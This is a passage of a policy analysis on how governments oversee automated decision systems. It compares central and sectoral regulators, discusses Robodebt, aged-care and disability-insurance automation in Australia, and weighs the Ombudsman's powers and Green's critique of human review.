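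The evidence on conglomerates is less encouraging. Taylor and Fleming found that, after about a decade, the mergers had done little to improve supervision of conglomerates. Except in Norway, lawmakers had not thoroughly reviewed the separate laws for each industry. Most of the new agencies also initially kept the old ones as divisions, which communicated little better than before. A vendor that sells to employers, lenders and government departments resembles a conglomerate. If a central regulator's employment and credit divisions applied different laws and rarely communicated, it might oversee that vendor no better than separate regulators would.

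Norway once had a single on-site inspection unit but split it into banking and insurance units around 2005. Moss lists the split among minor changes the agency considered as it took on new duties, but doesn't say why it happened. The split is only weak evidence for Engler's point about sector knowledge, since inspectors became more specialised even inside a merged agency.

The merger itself can also do damage. Taylor and Fleming warned developing countries that experienced bank supervisors might resign if they lost the pay and status of central bank employees. Interest groups could also fight over the contents of a new law, and the new agency might lack credibility at first. A country that moved its experts on credit models from the financial supervisor to a new AI regulator would take similar risks.

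Neither a single supervisor nor many supervisors prevented the financial crisis of 2007–08, so it is hard to blame either structure alone. *Reforming financial supervision and the role of central banks* argues that the crisis discredited regulatory competition, the usual justification for America's many supervisors. But Britain had a single supervisor from 1997 and broke it up in 2013.

Finance is also an imperfect comparison. The Scandinavian agencies mainly checked whether firms were solvent and left most consumer protection to ombudsmen, whereas oversight of high-stakes decisions mostly concerns how organisations treat individuals. A financial supervisor knows which banks exist because they need a licence, but any shop can start using a CV-ranking tool without one. The lessons about staff and budgets therefore transfer better than any lesson about preventing harm.

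### The costs of dispersal

Many of the objections to central oversight have a counterpart on the other side. Shared authority is normal in the United States, where the average law delegates to almost three executive agencies, according to *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*. Freeman and Rossi give examples of what can go wrong:

- **Gaps.** Before 2010, American financial regulation left some non-bank institutions without a regulator.
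- **Conflicting claims.** The futures regulator and the securities regulator both asserted authority over futures contracts based on securities.
- **Duplicated work.** A company that wanted to build a power line across federal land had to complete several agencies' procedures one after another, until nine agencies agreed on a joint process with a lead agency.

Fifteen federal agencies also had a part in food safety. In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, criticised the system for "inconsistent oversight, ineffective coordination, and inefficient use of resources".

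Limited expertise is likely to be a bigger problem in overseeing automated decisions than in overseeing food, because few regulators had reason to hire data scientists until recently. Dividing oversight among several regulators may also let companies seek out the most lenient one. *The architecture of supervision* (2019) lists fewer opportunities to do this as a benefit of centralising bank supervision.

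Freeman and Rossi nevertheless doubt that merging agencies is generally the solution. Congress rarely agrees to mergers, and kept the futures and securities regulators separate even after the financial crisis. A merger can also turn disputes between agencies into disputes within one. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed functions from more than 40 agencies after the attacks of September 2001, but in 2009 the GAO still found that the arrangements for drug investigations risked duplicating work and could endanger officers.

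They prefer coordination, and their best example is vehicle standards. The environmental and road safety agencies formed joint technical teams and pooled their data. The safety agency used the environmental agency's research to improve parts of its model, but each agency kept its own model. Working together helped with thin expertise and preserved some of the independence that Landau's argument requires. But both agencies had worked on vehicles for decades, and a small equality body would have much less to offer a partner.

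### Choosing function by function

A government can use different structures for different tasks. Biber (2012), responding to Freeman and Rossi, notes that lawmakers will always have to balance lumping decisions together against splitting them up. Camacho and Glicksman (2021), in *Designing Regulation Across Organizations*, argue that the best balance can differ from one task to another. For each of nine tasks, including funding, research, standard setting, inspection and enforcement, they ask how centralised authority is, how much the agencies' powers overlap, and how far the agencies coordinate.

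*The Governance Structure for Financial Regulation and Supervision in Europe* makes a similar argument about European finance. A single market with a single currency needs some common rules, it argues, but not a single supervisor, and centralising one function does not require centralising the others. For automated decisions, the arguments so far suggest the following division:

| Function | Better centralised | Better left to sectoral regulators |
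|---|---|---|
| Rule-making | Definitions, record-keeping and what counts as real human review | Standards of accuracy and acceptable reasons for a decision |
| Technical expertise | Most specialists and testing equipment | Enough staff to question the results |
| Register | The register itself | Using it to choose whom to inspect |
| Inspection | The vendor's software | How each deployer uses it |
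| Sanctions | Orders to a vendor with customers in several fields | Orders to deployers and fines |
| Complaints | One address for sending them | Decisions on individual complaints |

The case for centralising is strongest for technical expertise. Scandinavian experience supports it, and the objections are weak here because lobbyists and ministers have less reason to target a testing team that cannot punish anyone. The main risk is that a central team could make the same error for everyone, so regulators should be able to see its methods and commission another test.

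A register should also be central, because its value depends on listing every deployer of a given product. Running it takes little sector knowledge, and a mistaken entry is easy to correct.

The arguments for and against central rule-making are more evenly balanced. Common definitions prevent vendors from designing their tools to suit the most lenient regulator. But a bad central rule would affect every field, so there should be few central rules, and the law should require a review of them after a few years. Sectoral regulators should decide how accurate a tool has to be, because wrongly refusing someone a benefit has different consequences from wrongly refusing them an interview.

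Inspecting a vendor once saves work for everyone, but inspecting a deployer requires knowledge of how recruiters or loan officers behave. The strongest reasons to keep authority dispersed concern sanctions. An order to switch off a benefits system can delay people's income, and a regulator that doesn't understand the field could easily cause more harm than it prevents. Vendors are an exception because there may be no sectoral regulator with power over them, and Brookings describes regulating them as the "point of least friction" because they are relatively few. If several authorities can fine the same company for the same fault, the law should require each to take earlier fines into account.

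A central address for complaints helps people who don't know which regulator is responsible or whether software was involved. A sectoral regulator should then decide the case, because it can examine the human part of the decision as well.

A small country may not have enough people to staff this division. Taylor and Fleming consider a small financial sector the best justification for a merged supervisor, and by the same reasoning a small country could give one body most of these functions. This argument is less persuasive for a country the size of Poland.

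### One hiring tool, three employers

Suppose a ministry, a bank and a retailer all use one vendor's hiring tool. It lowers the score of anyone with a gap in their employment history, which affects more women than men. At each employer, 200 men and 200 women apply, and the tool shortlists 50 men and 39 women.

The women's rate is 78% of the men's, but one employer's figures are weak evidence. If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about one time in five. In the combined figures for all three employers (150 of 600 men and 117 of 600 women), it would arise by chance only about one time in 45. Pooling assumes that the jobs and applicants are reasonably similar, but it gives good reason to investigate what would otherwise be only a vague suspicion.

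A labour inspectorate oversees hiring by companies, and a civil service commission oversees hiring by ministries. The financial supervisor oversees a bank's lending but not its hiring. A woman whom the bank rejected for a job doesn't know this and complains to the financial supervisor.

With separate regulators, the financial supervisor has to forward the complaint to the labour inspectorate, which can obtain figures from the bank and the retailer. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in those figures about one time in 16. The inspectorate can strengthen its case only if someone notices that the ministry uses the same tool and the commission then supplies the ministry's figures. If the inspectorate, like the American EEOC, has no direct power over vendors, it also has to persuade the data protection authority to examine the model. If the investigation succeeds, the inspectorate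 can order the two companies to stop using the tool, but only the commission can act against the ministry, and the vendor can keep selling the tool to others.

Under a system with a central regulator, the financial supervisor forwards the complaint to that regulator, which can demand the model and all three sets of figures. It can then order the vendor to correct the tool for every customer. But it regulates only the software, so the inspectorate and the commission still have to examine what the recruiters did with the rankings.

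Suppose the law gives a coordinating office a register and a technical team, and gives the inspectorate power over vendors. The financial supervisor forwards the complaint to the inspectorate. The register shows that three employers use the tool, so the office collects figures from the inspectorate and the commission. The inspectorate obtains the model and passes it to the technical team for testing. The inspectorate can then order the vendor to correct the tool and the companies to stop using it in the meantime. It also sends its findings to the commission, which can then act against the ministry.

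The table counts a hand-off whenever one public body must pass the case or evidence to another, with a request and its reply counted as one hand-off. The case can stall at any hand-off and at a few other points. The counts leave out court appeals, which could delay all three arrangements.

| Stage | Separate regulators | Central regulator | Coordinating office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 hand-offs: complaint, ministry's figures | 1 hand-off: complaint | 3 hand-offs: complaint, companies' figures, ministry's figures |
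| Investigation | 1 hand-off: examination of the model | None | 1 hand-off: examination of the model |
| Correction | 1 hand-off: findings to the commission | 2 hand-offs: findings to the inspectorate and the commission | 1 hand-off: findings to the commission |
| Other points where the case can stall | 2: nobody notices the shared tool; nobody can give the vendor orders | 1: the regulator's own queue | None |
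| Total hand-offs | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Total points where the case can stall | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The coordinating office needs the most hand-offs, which is a real drawback. But forwarding a complaint and sending figures are routine tasks that a law can require within a couple of weeks. If the law set such deadlines and the bodies met them, a case could stall at only two points under the office, compared with three under the central regulator and four under separate regulators. Without the deadlines, the office would do slightly worse than the central regulator by this measure.

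Some of the office's advantage comes from the inspectorate's new power over vendors, which a legislature could grant without creating an office. A delay at the central regulator would also be more serious than one at the commission. Nobody corrects the tool for any employer while the case is stuck in the regulator's queue, whereas if the commission ignores the inspectorate's findings, the ministry's applicants suffer but the bank's and the retailer's do not.

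The central regulator and the coordinating office both depend on a single technical examination. If the examiners wrongly clear the tool, all three employers will probably keep using it. The commission could check the ministry's own figures, but with only 400 applicants it couldn't rule out chance. It would need the combined figures to have a reasonable prospect of finding the mistake.

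## Making oversight bind government departments

One of the three employers in the hiring example was a ministry, which a regulator would find much harder to discipline than the bank or the retailer. The usual penalties are much less effective against the state, which also has defences no company has.

Unlike a fine on a bank, which takes money from its owners, a fine on a government department moves public money from one account to another. Unless the finance ministry makes up the difference, the department may have less to spend on the people it wronged. The €2.75 million fine on the Dutch tax authority was about 0.16% of what the main compensation scheme for parents had paid out by the end of 2025. A fine still shows the public that officials broke the law, but an overseer can publish that finding without imposing one.

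Article 99 of the EU AI Act lets each member state decide how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so a country can allow full fines, cap them or rule them out. The GDPR has a similar clause, and countries have used it differently. The Dutch data protection authority has fined the country's tax authority, while German federal law forbids data protection fines on public authorities. For the EU's own institutions, the AI Act lets the European Data Protection Supervisor impose fines of up to €1.5 million for a prohibited practice and up to €750,000 for other breaches. A large company risks up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover for a prohibited practice, whichever is higher. Even if a country rules out fines on its departments, its market surveillance authority could still order a benefits agency to correct a high-risk system or stop using it.

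Ministers also have influence over the bodies that investigate them. They propose these bodies' budgets and usually choose their heads, and Poland's commission depends on a ministry for its inspectors. Unlike a bank, a department can cite cabinet confidentiality or national security when an investigator asks for documents. In Australia, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about federal agencies, but the Attorney-General can block a request from the Ombudsman by certifying that disclosure would harm the public interest, for example by revealing cabinet deliberations.

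The largest difference is that a government that loses a legal argument can ask parliament to change the law. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for officials who commission new laws, describes Australia's standard way of authorising automation by statute. The Act treats the computer's decision as made by a nominated person, usually the minister, a senior official or the agency itself. Such clauses became more important after 2018, when the Federal Court ruled in *Pintarich* that a computer-generated tax letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The clause lets a court hold the nominated person to account for the decision, although that person may never have seen the file.

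An earlier version of the guidance, from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025), adds that parliament's scrutiny committees generally expect the Act itself, not subordinate rules, to identify the decisions a computer may make. It also asks agencies to consider leaving some functions unautomated, such as the review of other decisions. These conventions are sensible, but a government with enough votes can ignore them. An overseer who may ask only whether a system is lawful therefore has little to examine once parliament has authorised it. The overseer's mandate also has to cover whether the department runs the system reasonably.

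### Robodebt

Centrelink, Australia's welfare payments service, pays benefits every fortnight and reduces each payment based on what the person earned in that fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, the Robodebt scheme compared the earnings people had declared with their annual income in tax records. If the figures differed and the person did not supply payslips or other evidence, the software spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and charged the person for the apparent overpayment.

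Suppose a cleaner earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other half. The figures here are invented and the rules simplified. The benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 in that fortnight. The cleaner earns nothing while unemployed and correctly receives A$600 for 13 fortnights, or A$7,800.

Averaging divides the year's A$26,000 by 26 and assumes earnings of A$1,000 in every fortnight. On that assumption, the benefit should have been A$200 a fortnight (600 − 0.5 × 800), or A$2,600 in all. The software therefore reports a debt of A$5,200, although the cleaner owes nothing. Averaging works for people who earn about the same all year, but many people on unemployment benefits have moved in or out of work during the year.

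The scheme raised more than A$1.7 billion in debts, according to iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*. It affected more than 400,000 people according to *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026), a policy paper by independent Australian MP Kate Chaney, and at least 450,000 according to her *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). On either figure, the average debt was around A$4,000. Chaney also notes links to self-harm and suicide in some cases.

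The scheme was meant to save taxpayers money, but in November 2020 the government agreed to a settlement worth A$1.8 billion, mostly refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, also at taxpayers' expense.

Nobody needed technical expertise to see what was wrong with Robodebt. The software calculated an average by simple division, and the question was whether the law allowed a department to treat that average as someone's actual earnings. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that it did not. Tribunal members repeatedly set aside debts based on averaging, but decisions at that level were unpublished, and the department did not appeal. An appeal might have produced a public ruling that applied to everyone. The government did not concede the point in the Federal Court until November 2019. A department that handles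 thousands of similar disputes can lose a few without publicity and continue the practice, which is one reason that individual appeals are a poor substitute for institutional oversight.

### How officials misled the Ombudsman

The Ombudsman investigated early and reported in April 2017. The report criticised how the scheme treated people but did not find it unlawful, and the departments later cited it in their own defence. In July 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, found that some officials had engaged in behaviour "designed to mislead and impede the Ombudsman". The investigators needed the earlier legal advice and an honest account of why the scheme had gone ahead despite it, and they depended on the departments they were investigating for both.

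The commission also found that deficiencies in the Ombudsman's own processes made the investigation less effective. The criticism is fair, since an investigator who receives an incomplete answer to a question about legality can ask for all the advice on the subject. But the Ombudsman could not search for that advice directly. The Auditor-General, who audits federal agencies and reports to parliament, had the power to enter their computer systems, and the Ombudsman did not. Iain Anderson, the Ombudsman at the time of the inquiry, told the commission that he had considered hiring specialists to search agencies' systems and check whether they had handed over everything. The commission rightly observed that such powers were unnecessary if an agency took part in good faith, but an overseer also has to be able to deal with agencies that don't.

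It recommended that the heads of departments and agencies have a statutory duty to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman. The bill that Mark Dreyfus, then Attorney-General, introduced in response went further. According to iTnews, it would require public servants to assist and make it an offence to withhold reasonable facilities from investigators. The bill would also let the Ombudsman inspect records remotely, for example through a user account or laptop provided by the agency.

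Personal duties of this kind deter officials better than fines, because they threaten officials' careers instead of their department's budget. "Best endeavours" is a vague standard, though, and an official who searches in the wrong place may satisfy it. The bill's access powers also don't apply where access would create an unacceptable security risk to the records. Someone outside the department should decide whether that risk exists, or the department will be able to withhold its own records.

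The government set aside A$2.3 million over four years, and A$700,000 a year after that, for the Ombudsman's complaints team. That might pay for only a handful of staff, and searching a department's systems for a withheld memo requires different staff from answering complaints.

### The two recommendations on automation

The Robodebt royal commission recommended that the government consider legislating "a consistent legal framework in which automation in government services can operate" (recommendation 17.1, quoted in Kate Chaney MP's *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat*, 2026). It also recommended that people affected by an automated decision have a clear way to seek review and a plain-language explanation of the process, and that departments publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them.

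Recommendation 17.2 asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for their technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use. This body would need a legal framework to give it an agreed standard to apply. If the framework existed without the body, departments would judge their own compliance.

According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, Chaney told parliament in September 2026 that the government had accepted both recommendations but implemented neither. The Ombudsman has published a guide to automated decisions since 2007 and updated it in March 2025, but agencies don't have to follow it. A December 2025 policy on AI in government binds agencies and requires impact assessments, but as Chaney points out, it is not legislation and applies only to AI.

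### Aged care

Since November 2025, assessors in Australia's aged-care system have had to use the Integrated Assessment Tool when an older person applies for government-funded care. The assessor records answers about the person's health and daily life. One algorithm then sets the level of funding, and another sets the person's priority for help at home. Assessors could not change a result they thought was wrong. According to Chaney, a reviewer could only reassess the person and enter the new answers into the same tool.

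iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that many people who had asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened were put in a lower class of support. The department had received 834 requests for internal review. This says little about how often the tool was wrong. Assessors had completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and at anything like that rate only a percent or two of people can have asked for a review. Some of the others were presumably satisfied, but a frail person has little reason to spend weeks on a review that ends with the same algorithm.

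The Ombudsman confirmed in April 2026 that it was investigating and published its report on 26 October. The report found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with either royal commission recommendation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department had released information on the funding algorithm on 6 October. The Ombudsman welcomed the release but was not sure that outside experts could use the information to reproduce the results.

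In its defence, the department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and the assessments from 2024–25. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The reply is strong because trials of the questions are weak evidence about an algorithm that the department later changed. But the investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct, so nobody outside the department knows how many people received too little care.

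The department's best argument for restricting overrides was that aged-care money is limited and standard rules share it out consistently. Assessors who meet applicants would probably raise support more often than they lowered it, and an applicant's funding could depend on which assessor visited. But a department can control this by requiring written reasons and tracking how often each assessor departs from the tool. If assessors in every region override the same kind of result, the tool is probably wrong, and without overrides the department would miss that warning.

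Neither the Ombudsman nor the assessors' managers could order a change, because the law did not give them the authority to replace a result. The report therefore recommended new legislation that would let officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" the recommendation, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

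Senators had already tried to change the law through the *Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill* (OpenAustralia, 2026). The Senate debated the bill on 2 July and passed it with support from the conservative opposition, the Greens and independents. It then needed approval from the lower house, where the government has a majority. By October the law still gave assessors no power to override the tool. The government instead expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, 14 months after the tool became compulsory. It has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027.

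### Disability insurance

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for Australians with serious disabilities. A 2026 government bill to reform it would allow computers to make "evaluative determinations". iTnews quotes the bill's explanatory memorandum, which defines the term to include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. Decisions about a person's support often depend on words such as "reasonable", which legislators choose because they cannot foresee every case. A formula can apply a fixed rule to such cases, but whoever writes it then exercises the discretion in advance for everybody.

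Ed Santow, a former Australian Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill lacked safeguards against wrong or unlawful decisions and would make automated decisions harder to review. Chaney had warned in March that a review could take up to 90 days, and that even a successful appeal to the independent tribunal would only lead to another assessment and another run of the program. If so, the tribunal cannot correct a wrong result itself.

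Robodebt was unlawful, so a court could eventually rule against it. The disability bill would legally authorise automation from the start. Someone harmed by a badly chosen formula could still argue that the agency had misapplied the Act, but not that a person should have made the judgement. The best time to object is therefore before parliament votes. A government could publish the proposed formula and its test results with the bill, so that members of parliament know what they are authorising.

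### A promised framework and a private bill

In July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies, as one of five AI safety priorities. techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026) describes the framework's purpose as fair, accurate and transparent decision-making, "including in the context of emerging technologies such as AI". That wording is broad enough to cover systems that apply simple rules, as Robodebt did. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Chaney dubious about devil in the AI detail* (2026), ministers spoke in August of regulating how agencies used AI for automated decisions, but gave no date. If the final framework covers only AI, it will not apply to schemes like Robodebt, which prompted the framework.

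Chaney introduced her own bill, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026, on 7 September. It would set one standard for the whole federal government, with human override for high-risk decisions and a right to quick review, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). OPAX, an independent site that follows parliament, lists further provisions in a machine-written summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Agencies would have to assess risks before automating and explain decisions to the people affected. The bill would prohibit automating discretionary judgements, with exceptions. It would also give the Commonwealth Ombudsman review and audit functions and create a public register of systems.

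The bill therefore conflicts with the government's plans for disability insurance. It would regulate automation that other laws permit. But a framework law binds departments, not parliament, which can depart from it in a later Act. Had Chaney's bill been law in 2025, the government could still have proposed its disability reforms with a clause exempting them. The law would at least force a government to write the exemption into a bill, where senators could see it and vote against it.

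The bill is unlikely to pass in its present form because the government is developing its own safeguards. The Attorney-General's spokesperson said consultation was continuing so that the framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable". The OPAX record, dated 7 September, lists the bill as before parliament and dates its second reading stage to the day it was introduced. More consultation is a weak reason for delay, since the Attorney-General's Department had already finished consulting on this subject in January 2025. Chaney's evidence of public support is also weak. Nearly 80% of 761 respondents wanted mandatory rules, but they were constituents who chose to answer their own MP's survey.

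### Which powers work against a department

An overseer first needs access to a department's systems and staff, because otherwise it has to rely on what the department writes. In both Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal, officials gave false or incomplete answers. Access to Robodebt's software alone would not have been enough. Anyone could have worked out how it averaged incomes, but the legal advice was in the departments' files. An overseer therefore needs to search correspondence as well as code, and to interview junior staff without their managers present.

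Contracts with vendors can also keep the workings of a department's systems secret. A British private member's bill, the UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*, would prohibit public bodies from buying systems that cannot be scrutinised. This is a practical solution because a department can bargain over access before it signs a contract but has little leverage afterwards.

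Suspension is the strongest power and the hardest to use well, because switching off a benefits system may leave people without income. A narrower order can avoid this by stopping only the harmful consequence. In 2017, for example, an order could have halted new Robodebt notices while Centrelink kept paying benefits. Neither the Ombudsman nor the Auditor-General can issue such an order, and OPAX's summary of the Chaney bill does not mention one.

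Ministers will object that an unelected official should not be able to stop a policy that voters chose. The objection has some force, and a law could meet it by letting the minister lift a suspension, provided the minister gives parliament written reasons within a few days. A minister who believed in the system could keep it running, but one who had seen legal advice that it was unlawful would take a considerable personal risk by doing so. In aged care, however, a suspension would have done little good, because the law required the use of the algorithm and gave nobody authority to decide in its place.

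Published findings cost less and provoke less resistance. They work best when the department must accept or reject each recommendation by a deadline and give reasons, rather than simply "noting" it. Even accepted recommendations may not be carried out. The Australian government accepted recommendations 17.1 and 17.2, yet in October 2026 the Ombudsman found that a large department had not complied with them. The law should therefore require a dated plan for every accepted recommendation and let the overseer report each year on what the department has done.

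The effect of a report to parliament depends on who holds the votes. The aged-care bill passed the Senate because the government lacked a majority there, then went to the lower house, where the government had one. Chaney credits a "Senate revolt" with forcing the government to offer its limited review route. She is a critic of the government, but the sequence of events supports her account. If one party had controlled both houses, the same report might have led only to a debate.

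An auditor who answers to the legislature is the least exposed to pressure from ministers. In Australia, a parliamentary committee must approve the government's choice of Auditor-General, who serves a single ten-year term. The committee also comments publicly on the audit office's budget. But the Attorney-General can keep sensitive passages out of a public audit report, and did so in 2018 with an audit of army vehicles.

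### Where to put the function

Recommendation 17.2 left open which body should monitor automated decisions. Chaney chose the Ombudsman, and there are three serious alternatives.

| Host | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | Hears from the people affected, and can criticise decisions that are lawful but unreasonable | Can only recommend, and tends to start after the harm |
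| Information commissioner | Already handles privacy and agencies' duties to publish information | Most harmful rules don't breach privacy law |
| Auditor-General | Direct access to systems, and the strongest independence from ministers | Examines a small selection of programmes and does not resolve complaints |
| New body | Can have purpose-built powers and specialist staff | Slow to set up, with a budget and first appointments that ministers control |

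The aged-care investigation is the best evidence for oversight by the Ombudsman. It took about six months from confirmation to report, while the Dutch data protection authority took more than four and a half years from tip to fine. It also addressed a question that a court would have found difficult, because the Ombudsman could call the result unreasonable even though the department was following the law.

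Complaints are an unreliable way to find faults in automated systems, though. Robodebt drew many complaints, and the investigation that followed still missed the central fault. Investigators may also have less time for each complaint now. Language models have drastically increased the workload of many complaints-handling bodies, according to Boughey (2026) in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. An Ombudsman who oversees automation should have separate staff who choose systems to inspect whether or not anyone has complained, with a budget that the complaints team cannot use.

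The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) is better suited to overseeing disclosure than to overseeing automated decisions as a whole. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by privacy law must explain in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use and what types of decisions those programs make. The OAIC's *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) asked in May how that duty should work in practice. The office has experience checking what agencies publish, and found in January that few of them disclosed their use of automation. But Centrelink's debts would still have been wrong even if the OAIC had confirmed that the agency handled tax data properly and described the averaging accurately.

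The Auditor-General has the access and independence that the Ombudsman lacked in 2017. An audit can test a system in depth, even one that has produced no complaints because the people affected don't know about it. But doing all of the oversight would change the nature of the office. Auditors usually assess whether a department has carried out a policy effectively, and they avoid judging the policy itself. An auditor who also had to approve systems or rule on complaints would be auditing the results of their own decisions.

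A new body would make most sense if a government wanted to give it powers that don't fit an ombudsman, such as ordering departments to suspend systems. An ombudsman relies on persuasion, and departments may become more guarded with an investigator who can also shut down their systems. But Australia has failed to establish a framework in more than three years, and a new institution would take even longer. It would also start without the flow of complaints that alerted the Ombudsman to the aged-care tool.

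For a country in Australia's position, the Ombudsman is the best body to run this oversight, and it should have direct access to systems and its own technical inspectors. A court could hold the power to suspend a system, so that the investigator doesn't also give the order. It would act quickly on the Ombudsman's application and hear the department's reply. The Auditor-General should audit a few of the highest-stakes systems each year and check whether the Ombudsman's inspectors are finding the faults they should. Parliament should approve the choice of Ombudsman and comment on the office's budget, as it already does for the Auditor-General.

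## Requiring a justification before a system is used

In the Australian cases, the Ombudsman investigated only after software had begun to determine people's debts or care. A legislature can instead require a department to justify a system before using it. Green (2022) argues for this in detail in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He believes governments have relied on the wrong safeguard, an employee who checks the software's output in each case.

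### What the policies assume

Green collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned American risk scores used in criminal justice and child protection. He sorted them by the principle each emphasised. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 require that staff keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

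The survey shows what policymakers expect of human reviewers. Green used other researchers' experiments and field studies to judge whether people can meet these expectations. People tend to defer to automated advice, even after training and explicit instructions to check it. When they override it, they often do so in the wrong cases. Police in London believed that a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

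In the studies Green cites, explaining the software's output did not help people use its predictions better, as policymakers often hope it will, and sometimes made them trust wrong recommendations more.

Green concludes that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies assume, though he cites one evaluation in which child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. The findings about judges may also apply less well to benefits decisions, because a caseworker who wrongly awards a payment faces less public anger than a judge who releases someone dangerous.

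He also argues that human oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable and shifts the blame to junior staff. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a score of a defendant's risk of rearrest, when passing sentence, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed it without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, so the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough to change one. In Detroit, after officers arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, though he has also admitted that the system is wrong 96% of the time.

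These cases show officials using human oversight as a defence, but not that they would have given up the systems without it, so this part of Green's argument has weaker support. The defence is still common. Veterans Affairs Canada, which uses software to summarise records for disability claims, stresses that its employees always review the information and make the final decision. That is reassuring only if an employee would notice a diagnosis missing from the summary.

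### When human review helps

Later findings are more mixed. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses were in decision tasks. But where the AI was no better than the people, the combination did better than either alone.

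This is a demanding comparison. Suppose caseworkers judge 80% of files correctly, the software judges 90% correctly, and caseworkers using the software judge 86% correctly. The meta-analysis would count that as a loss because the software does better alone, although claimants are better off than they were with caseworkers alone. Whether 86% is a failure depends on whether the department could properly let the software decide alone.

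Human review probably helps most when the reviewer has information the software lacks. An aged-care assessor who has visited someone's home has such information, but an official who sees only the data the software has already processed usually does not. As software improves, that official will have less to add.

In hiring, many employers that use automated tools probably have no real human reviewer. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers and Partners. The sample is small, but in its plans for new guidance on automated decisions, the ICO (2026) also refers to evidence of inconsistent human involvement.

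Better design can improve review. Green accepts that asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion can help, although it uses up some of the time the software was meant to save. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the work among people who correct individual outputs, developers who watch the overall results, and compliance staff who enforce the rules, and judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. That is a much better standard than a signature on each file, but the framework doesn't show that divided review works.

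The EDPS (2026) similarly says that the effectiveness of human oversight depends significantly on its design, and wants more formal, fail-safe processes where the risk is high. Green doubts that design can solve the whole problem. Departments usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the predictions themselves. Even perfect reviewers would not help if the system's purpose were unjust.

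### Green's alternative

Green would require a department to write a report establishing that an algorithm's use in high-stakes decisions is acceptable at all before using it. For some uses, such as facial recognition by police, he thinks no level of accuracy would justify them.

If the use is acceptable, the department assesses how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that task. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, uses data that measure the right thing, and is open to outside examination. The standard rises with the harm an error would do. Green combines the two assessments as follows:

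| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

Robodebt would have failed this assessment because averaging was not a trustworthy way to work out a past overpayment, even though that task may need little discretion.

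If staff will work with the algorithm, the department also has to show that the combination works. Green suggests quick, cheap experiments with members of the public first, then experiments with the staff who will use the system. A benefits department could give one group of caseworkers complete files and another group the same files with the software's recommendations. It could include some recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many the caseworkers catch. The department should adopt the system only if decisions improve and staff can do the checking expected of them. It also needs a plan for monitoring overrides after launch, because people's behaviour changes over time.

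The department then publishes the report and waits for approval. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's permission to use surveillance technology. The council discusses each department's report at a public meeting and can reject the proposal.

For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, invites comments and explains how it dealt with them. This is considerably weaker than a council vote because the agency itself decides whether to go ahead, although a court may later strike down the rule if the agency ignored the comments. A legislature that wants real democratic approval would have to give the decision to an elected body.

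### Canada, the EU and New South Wales

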